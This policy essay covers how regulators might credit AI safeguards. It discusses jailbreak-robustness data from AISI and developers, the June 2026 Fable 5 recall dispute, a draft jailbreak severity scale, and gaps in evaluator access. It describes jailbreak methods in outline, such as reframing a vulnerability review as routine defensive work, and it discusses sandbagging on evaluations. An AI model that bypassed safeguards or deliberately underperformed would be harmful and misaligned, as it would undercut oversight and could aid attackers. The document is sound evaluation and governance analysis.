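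Chance also affects results, so METR's protocol has testers repeat the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold. If they can't achieve this, they treat the model as above the threshold. To rule out a success rate above 5% on a single task with that confidence, a tester needs to see 59 failures in a row. An attacker who makes 59 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so even a 5% rate may be too high to dismiss for attacks that are easy to repeat.

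If sandbagging is a concern, testers should also fine-tune the model on good examples of the task itself, because removing refusals and training on other tasks both failed in Taylor and colleagues' contest. When nobody can write good examples, a single test is hard to rely on near a threshold, even if testers repeat it many times.

METR would have the evaluators declare, under their own names, that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Others could later check both claims by letting another team try to beat the score and by comparing the model's projected ability with what it turned out to do. A developer whose projections kept proving too low could then use its own record to set a larger margin.

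## How well safeguards hold against determined users

Anyone who wants safeguards to lower a model's regulatory status has to show that the safeguards hold up against determined users. The best public evidence comes from AISI, whose staff pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A jailbroken model answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking had come to take more work. In tests on requests about biological misuse, AISI's experts broke one leading system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Another, released six months later, took them more than 7 hours because they had to develop a new attack.

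The results from 2026 mostly concern hacking. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

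In July, OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as developing exploits, and they did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

When testing GPT-5.6, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had information that no customer gets. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they could see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. A novice starting from nothing would take far longer. But in February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so attacks may come to depend less on expert time and more on computing power.

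### Uneven protection

Safeguards vary so much that results for one system are a poor guide to another. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Even within one category of misuse, some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

How long safeguards hold depends heavily on the category of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies of AISI reported that biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers often build extra monitoring for only one category, and biological weapons have fewer harmless uses than hacking tools, so a strict filter on biological requests blocks less legitimate work. If cyber safeguards used to take minutes to break, the six hours for GPT-5.5 may be real progress.

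More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In AISI's data, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

Results can also differ within one family of models. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 models on a fixed set of known jailbreaks, with no classifiers running. Astra refused 97.3% of the jailbreaks aimed at high-risk biology, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. A regulator would therefore need separate results for each model on sale.

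### Bug bounties and developers' own tests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If people found such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 1,000 hours without one would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average.

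That is far longer than AISI has needed for any system with a published time, but the hours are not equivalent. Bounty hunters may spend much of their time trying the same obvious attacks, and they probably see less of the system than AISI does. Anthropic has since opened a programme for security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

OpenAI automated much of its search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, then tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks. After further fixes, it succeeded on none.

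The final result of zero applies only to that attack. AISI found other jailbreaks within hours, which suggests that even a very large search by the developer is weak evidence that none remain.

Astra refused 91.5% of known cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and refusal rates for biology rose from 6–10% to 97–98%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat its earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the model has probably learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

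Four private firms also attacked Astra and were told which layer had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that both defeated OpenAI's policies and left the model's ability intact. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. None of these tests repeats AISI's work on GPT-5.6, so there is no comparable figure in expert hours. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

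### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A count of jailbreaks is not very informative, because a narrow jailbreak may unlock only one answer. Suppose a harmful project needs 50 answers and each narrow jailbreak takes an hour to find. The attacker needs 50 hours, and the company gets 50 chances to notice. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find unlocks all 50 answers, and the attacker can pass it on to others.

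Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores a jailbreak's breadth separately from how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic rejected one early claim of a Fable 5 jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### What an answer rate of 1 in 20 means

xAI's old limit of 1 answer in 20 restricted queries sounds strict, but users can ask more than once. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts is

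1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to xAI's old limit and to Astra's failure rates on known jailbreaks, again with no classifiers running.

| Attempts | 5% (xAI's old limit) | 8.5% (Astra, cyber) | 1.8% (Astra, severe biology requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 64% | 83% | 30% |
| 60 | 95% | 99.5% | 66% |

Real attempts are not independent, partly because requests differ. An average success rate of 5% could mean that a model always answers one particular request out of 20 and always refuses the other 19. Repeating any of those 19 requests would then never work, but a user who tried all 20 would always get one answer.

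Attackers also learn from refusals. If their chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, ten attempts give them a 63% chance of at least one answer. At a fixed 5%, they would need about 20 attempts for the same chance. If they find a universal jailbreak, the model may start answering nearly everything, making the original 5% a poor estimate of their chance of success.

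One of OpenAI's tests comes closer to what a regulator needs. The attacker adapts to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts.

### How monitoring and bans change the result

A single answer is rarely enough to cause serious harm. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, which gives the company time to notice. It can then block the account's requests more strictly, cut off its access to the riskiest abilities, or ban it.

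The following figures are invented. Suppose that each refusal carries a 10% chance that the company closes the account. If *b* is that chance and *p* is the 5% answer rate, the chance of getting one answer before a ban is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *b* − *pb*) = 0.05 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 34%

Patience no longer improves the attacker's odds, because this figure already counts every attempt they can make before the ban. But an attacker who can open seven accounts is back to about a 95% chance of success, so bans work much better if the company checks who its customers are.

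The benefit is larger when the attacker needs several answers, as long as there is no universal jailbreak:

| An attacker who needs ten answers from one account | Chance of getting all ten |
|---|---|
| 5% answer rate, bans only after refusals | About 1 in 42,000 |
| Universal jailbreak with a 95% answer rate, bans only after refusals | 95% |
| The same jailbreak, with a 10% chance of a ban after every request | 37% |

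A good jailbreak triggers hardly any refusals, so a company that looks only at refusals will probably miss the attack. The company also has to check the answers the model gave.

OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without monitors, failed to refuse 41% of known cyber jailbreaks. If the two layers failed independently, about 8% of those attempts would get past both:

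0.41 × 0.194 ≈ 0.08

The same calculation for high-risk biology gives about 5%, even though the model alone refused only 5.8% of the jailbreaks. Both results are rough because the model and the monitors were evaluated on different test sets.

Assuming that the layers fail independently is also optimistic. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make them less likely to fail on the same requests. Yet AISI kept finding cyber jailbreaks that worked against GPT-5.6's safeguards as a whole, which would be very unlikely if the layers failed independently.

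### When safeguards could count in a threshold decision

A regulator could still give developers some credit for safeguards, at least for duties that concern the public product. Theft and internal use would need separate duties.

The developer would first need test results that outsiders can trust. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, its internal policies and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. This kind of access helps testers find weaknesses faster and see how much the system depends on any one layer.

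Safeguard tests would be most useful if they reported how many hours of expert work the safeguards withstood, with separate figures for each kind of misuse. How many hours are enough depends on whom the threshold is meant to cover. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break may stop a lone novice until someone publishes the jailbreak, but they would barely delay a funded team with six months. Testing one model alone can also miss some risks. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that outputs from a safeguarded model helped recover about 40% of a capability gap in an open model.

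Tests before release go out of date, so the credit for safeguards should also depend on monitoring afterwards. The developer could report how often it found harmful answers that got through, how long it took to notice them, and what it did about the accounts involved. A regulator could check this by having testers send harmful requests from ordinary accounts and counting how many led to action.

Speed of repair matters because a jailbreak does damage for as long as it works. If *f* is the average time from one fix to the next universal jailbreak, and *r* is the time the company takes to notice and fix it, then

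share of time exposed = *r* ÷ (*f* + *r*)

If attackers find a new jailbreak 30 days after each fix and the developer takes three days to block it, attackers have a working jailbreak 9% of the time. If fixes take 15 days, that rises to a third. OpenAI has a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock, which should shorten the repair time, *r*. But *r* is measured from when the first attacker finds the jailbreak, and a careful attacker won't report it. Someone other than the developer should also confirm each fix. AISI could not do this for the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

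The regulator and the developer should agree in advance what happens when safeguards fail. The developer could add a narrow jailbreak to its list of flaws to fix. A universal jailbreak that leaves the model's ability intact should immediately trigger restrictions, such as refusing more requests from everyone or limiting the riskiest abilities to vetted users. OpenAI has trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to high-risk accounts, so it could probably extend that boundary to all users quickly, though cyber defenders would lose useful help while it applied.

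If the developer missed the deadline for a fix, the regulator would go back to judging the model by its ability without safeguards. For the invented hacking model, the score would rise from 4% to 53%. Without such a rule, the developer would have to decide during an incident whether to restrict its own product, while customers complained and competitors kept selling theirs.

The credit should also have an end date. AISI points out that a given level of ability becomes cheaper to build over time, so someone will eventually offer it without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give defenders time to prepare. Once attackers can easily get the same ability elsewhere, one company's safeguards prevent much less harm, and the regulator would have to reconsider both the credit and the threshold.

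## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market after researchers found a way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models. The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts, and they were also judging different versions of the model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two shared one underlying model, as the later 5.2 versions also did, but Fable had strong safeguards and Mythos had fewer. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, could use Mythos. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved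 its release.

### From Amazon's report to the relaunch

Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable to do something its safeguards were meant to block. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic privately showed the research, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they reworded the task as routine defensive work. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

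On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that people could jailbreak Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Accounts of the next day conflict. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

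At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

On June 26 the government relaxed the controls to let approved organisations use Mythos again, while Fable stayed blocked (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models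 and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

### Three versions of one model

| Version | What it could do | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable with its safeguards working | Ordinary work and some defensive security work | Anthropic, when it compared Fable's risk with that of models already on sale |
| Fable with Amazon's technique | Find some flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one | Anthropic, as evidence that the bypass was minor; officials, as evidence that the safeguards could fail |
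| The model with few or no safeguards, as in Mythos | By Anthropic's account, find and exploit flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts | Officials, as the danger that the safeguards were holding back |

Anthropic reasoned mainly from the second version. It found that an attacker could do very little with Fable and this particular technique, and concluded that a recall was disproportionate. Officials reasoned from the third version. They thought the technique showed that the public might be able to reach Mythos's abilities through Fable.

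The two sides disagree about whether that was true. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The hypothetical hacking model scored 4% as deployed and 53% with no safeguards and a good scaffold. On that scale, officials were describing a jump to somewhere near 53%, while Anthropic was describing a rise of perhaps one or two percentage points.

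Testers could settle this fairly simply by collecting flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models cannot, then using Amazon's technique to see how many of them Fable finds. If Fable found nearly as many as Mythos, the officials would be right. The flaws in Amazon's report were too easy for this test, because Fable's success on flaws that every model can find shows almost nothing about how much of its ability the technique unlocked. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in that report, so it is good evidence that Amazon's results were harmless but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless.

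### What the government has explained

Lutnick's stated reason in the letter was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain how he had reached that conclusion. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he named no military use that the models made possible, and that the rule he cited covers a defined set of countries while his order covered every foreign national. Reuters reported on the letter on June 15, and Bloomberg published it the next day.

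A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos, which never had Fable's safeguards. An earlier quarrel might explain it. Officials told Axios that they had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the entity was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut it off without being threatened. Since Mythos 5 came out only on June 9, the quarrel was presumably about its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

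The order in which the models returned suggests that officials trusted limits on access more than they trusted filters. They allowed the more dangerous version back first, for users they could name. According to Tech Policy Press, Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners. Fable, which had far stronger filters but was open to anyone, returned four days later.

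Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department. He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

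In its relaunch announcement, Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the change and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and the announcement gives no test results from CAISI. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying publicly that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, but that comment does not rate its safeguards.

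If Anthropic's account is right, CAISI's high opinion of the original safeguards is odd, because their failure prompted the order. CAISI may have formed that opinion after June 12. Officials may also have accepted that the safeguards were strong but still thought them too weak for a model as capable as Mythos. These two explanations imply quite different rules for the next developer.

The voluntary framework that followed from the president's June 2 order has not resolved this. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and kept it private, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, said outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. Kessler told the committee that companies now know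 his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's process, so developers have good reason to want to know which version officials will judge.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's factual claim about Amazon's findings is strong. The company says less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small and much older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Moussouris, who appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the research by then, also thought it showed ordinary defensive work.

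Anthropic explains the episode by how it had set its classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests and also a wide band of probably harmless ones, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing of value. Anthropic says Amazon's technique falls inside this band. On that view, the government treated a bypass of the filter as a dangerous failure when it was not one.

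Anthropic's other argument was about precedent. In its June 12 statement, it warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. If the government's standard was that a model must have no jailbreaks, this is almost certainly true, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025.

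But the government could have been applying a narrower standard, under which a bypass justifies a recall only if the model is unusually dangerous without its safeguards. That standard would have affected very few models in June 2026. GPT-5.5 would have stayed on sale despite the universal jailbreak that AISI found in it, because it was less dangerous without its safeguards. Anthropic's warning still has some merit, because models with the abilities of Mythos were bound to become common, and a rule that affected one company in June could affect all of them within a year.

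### The case for the government

The best reason for the order is Anthropic's description of Mythos. If that model is better at hacking than nearly all human experts, Fable's safeguards were all that kept hundreds of millions of people from having it. A flaw in safeguards is more serious when the model behind them is more capable, so officials had reason to worry about more than the few flaws that Amazon tested.

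They also had to decide quickly. On that Friday they had a report from a company that both they and Anthropic trusted and, by their account, similar findings from five others. They could not yet know how far the technique reached. A temporary halt makes sense if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the technique opens much more than the first report showed, *H* is the harm that could follow before anyone found out, and *C* is the cost of the halt. With invented figures of $10 billion for the harm and $200 million for the halt, a 2% chance is enough to break even. Anthropic follows similar logic when it treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule that out.

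This argument is much stronger for the first few days of a halt than for the eighteenth day. A halt gives time to test, and testing should soon show whether *p* is high or close to zero. Anthropic says it could already show on June 12 that other models matched the reported results.

Some evidence about the safeguards also favours the government. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own model card for Fable describes a jailbreak by AISI. AISI took hours to develop it for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic maintains that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which can also be true if AISI's was narrower. Still, officials who had read the card would have had less reason to assume that Amazon's finding was the worst one available.

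Developers also have an interest in calling jailbreaks minor. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that laboratories dispute the severity of what testers report, set their own deadlines for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act. Their complaint is about the whole industry, but it fits the officials' account of June 12. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), Amodei spent three calls arguing that the bypass was not a jailbreak that removed the model's guardrails. He may well have been right, but officials had only his own account to rely on.

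Anthropic then produced a fix in under three weeks, which counts against Moussouris's view that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Moussouris's prediction that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders held up, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The weakest part of the government's case is its decision to restrict access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a hospital's security team in Canada lost access. That makes little sense as a response to a jailbreak. It makes more sense as a response to foreign intelligence services, but then the government needed to explain why a bypass that found minor flaws would matter to those services.

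The legal basis is also doubtful, because export law mostly concerns the transfer of a technology, which for an AI model would be its weights. Fable's users receive only answers to their prompts, from the version with safeguards on. Harvard Law Review's essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model. The government could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on enough of those answers, a risk Anthropic itself has often warned about. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible, though the facts were murky.

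Critics have suggested other motives for the order. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after a dispute over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether objective security concerns were driving the order. Nobody outside the government can rule out other motives without seeing its analysis, but such motives would not affect whether the reasoning above is sound.

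### Comparing a model with what else is available

Anthropic's main defence was that attackers could get the same results elsewhere. Whether that should matter depends partly on how old the comparison model is.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. For Anthropic's higher biology threshold, a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed in time, a competitor's recent release can't make a new model look safe.

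Anthropic's policy now depends more on what other companies do. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what its competitors did. It now considers the risk from the whole industry, because if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same.

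A baseline that moves with the market has a well-known flaw, which OpenAI's researchers acknowledged when they compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models. In a hypothetical example, a result counts only if a new model beats the best available one by at least five percentage points on a set of hacking tasks. The best model today scores 20%, and each new release adds four points, so none of them counts.

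| Release | Score | Gain over the best available model | Gain over the original 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 28% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Fourth | 36% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Eighth | 52% | 4 points | 32 points |

The second release counts under the fixed baseline, but no release ever counts under the moving one, even though the eighth is above the 50% threshold used for the invented model. In general, if each release may add just under *d* points, *n* releases can add almost *n* × *d*. This can happen without any company acting in bad faith, since each can truthfully point to the previous release.

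Total risk can also rise when abilities stay the same. If five companies sell equally capable models and each has a 10% chance of leaving a serious hole in its safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The fifth model doesn't increase what the best attacker could do with a jailbroken model, but it gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to break.

A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Over time, nearly every new model will exceed the tools of 2021, including many that give criminals nothing they can't already download for free. Withdrawing such a model does little to stop attackers and takes a useful tool from defenders. Moussouris made this complaint about the order, since export controls can't reach foreign open-weight models.

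The two baselines suit different decisions. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a developer has duties such as testing and security, because those duties should not lapse when a competitor becomes careless. For an emergency recall, the government needs to know how much harm the recall would prevent, which depends on what attackers could use instead. Anthropic's comparison was therefore relevant to the June 12 order, but it would be a poor reason to exempt the model behind Fable from a capability threshold.

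Even for a recall, a competitor's model should count as available only if attackers can get the ability from it without bypassing its safeguards. Otherwise, a company could justify its own weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's. Anthropic's comparison mostly meets this standard, since the company said that other public models found the flaws without any bypass.

Fable's filters also depend on what other models can do. Anthropic aims to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and treats the search for easier ones as low-risk. As those models improve, this rule therefore permits Fable to use more of its ability. It is hard to see how a classifier could know, before anyone has found a flaw, which models could find it.

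### The proposed scale for jailbreaks

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, so that companies and governments would have common terms for the next argument of this kind. It has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
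- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

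Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, the top of the scale, while an example of a common database attack found in any tutorial rates CJS-0, the bottom. Anthropic also gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

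Amazon's report would score very differently depending on whose account is right:

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same output | At or near the maximum, because it opened the abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Fairly low, because it took several manual steps | Not public |
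| Discoverability | Disputable | Disputable |
| Level | CJS-0 | Near the top of the scale |

The discoverability score for Amazon's technique is disputable because the technique could fit two of the draft's descriptions. A technique so easy to find that it is effectively public gets the full score, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Amazon's technique was apparently simple, and Amazon reported it privately.

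The scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to capability gain, which people can test. If the developer runs that test, the company with the most to lose decides whether the score stops at zero. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. Its four criteria overlap with Anthropic's but add depth, which separates a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that lasts through a long task. That difference is important in hacking, where an attack may take hours.

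Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was not in the initial group, though Anthropic invited other developers to join. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks, and says it will begin countermeasures against the most severe ones immediately. The published version was still labelled an early draft in late November 2026.

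## Disputes over whether the strongest version was tested

Every rule about which version counts depends on someone making that version. For a closed model, usually only the developer can make it, and the developer also bears the duties that a high score triggers. Outside evaluators can test only what the developer gives them, for as long as it allows. Since 2025, evaluators and former staff have complained that the version provided for testing was too weak, too early or available too briefly.

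### Steven Adler's criticism of OpenAI

Steven Adler, who wrote in Lawfare that he had led dangerous-capabilities work at OpenAI, made the best-known complaint in 2025. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argued that developers were not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. For the invented hacking model, the specially trained version is the one that scored 61% rather than 53%.

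Adler mainly criticized OpenAI's handling of a promise that no other company had made. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, and would do so before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Adler called this vision "truly laudable" but found little public evidence that OpenAI was carrying it out.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of only its older, less capable models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the o3-mini safety report mentioned a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but gave none for newer models. Other companies had promised less. Bowen and colleagues' review shows that several had published little even about versions that don't refuse requests, which are easier to make than versions trained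 for a dangerous task.

OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. That was probably true, but it didn't answer Adler, who was holding OpenAI to its own promise. He said "the public deserves to know" if the company was not following through, as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

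On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced the promise with the narrower rule that ties fine-tuning to the access attackers will have. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI's own list of changes describes the new passage as giving more detail on elicitation. Both descriptions are fair, since the instructions on refusals and scaffolds became more exact while the promise on fine-tuning narrowed. The new wording let OpenAI skip the test on a closed model without breaking its framework, but it gave no evidence of what the test would have found.

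One reader objected that nobody has built the most capable version of a model by release day, because people keep improving scaffolds afterwards. Adler mostly agreed, but answered that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test them. Failing to test these is harder to excuse, because the company has already paid to build them.

Task-specific fine-tuning does not seem to have become common since. The clearest published example is still OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. The 2026 system cards for Astra and Mythos 5.1 describe helpful-only versions, which have no added skills. Developers have therefore moved towards testing without safeguards, but much less towards testing the fine-tuned version Adler wanted. For closed models with secure weights, testing without safeguards may reasonably estimate what attackers can do, but it does not use fine-tuning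 to check for sandbagging.

### What evaluators need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
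|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Sending prompts and reading the outputs | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also some internal data, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of the developer's own tests | A release with a significant jump in ability |
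| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internal states, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and red-team transcripts | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, which the code leaves vague. The levels are useful for comparing access arrangements, but they don't identify the elicitation state. Under them, testing a helpful-only model with its classifiers off still counts as black-box access, because the evaluator only sends prompts and reads outputs. Two evaluators could both truthfully report black-box access even if one tested the invented model's 4% version and the other tested its 53% version.

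Each kind of missing access undermines a different conclusion:

| What the evaluator lacks | What the evaluator can't then conclude |
|---|---|
| A safeguards-removed version | That the model is unable to do the task, since it may have refused |
| Fine-tuning access | That further training would not add dangerous skill or uncover a hidden ability |
| The model's raw reasoning | That a failure was a real limit, and not a refusal or deliberate underperformance |
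| The final checkpoint (the saved version that the company will release) | That the result applies to the model on sale |
| Enough time | That a low score reflects the model more than the evaluator's setup |
| Enough computing power | That the score had stopped rising |

These gaps matter mainly when the score is low, so poor access tends to produce false reassurance. But Charnock and colleagues point out that giving evaluators more time can also correct an overestimate, because they can re-run a test that gave a surprising result.

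They say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs. But evaluators also need to test the final checkpoint. If they start 20 business days before release, the developer may change the model significantly while they work. If they wait for the final checkpoint, the developer has to delay the release or accept a rushed test.

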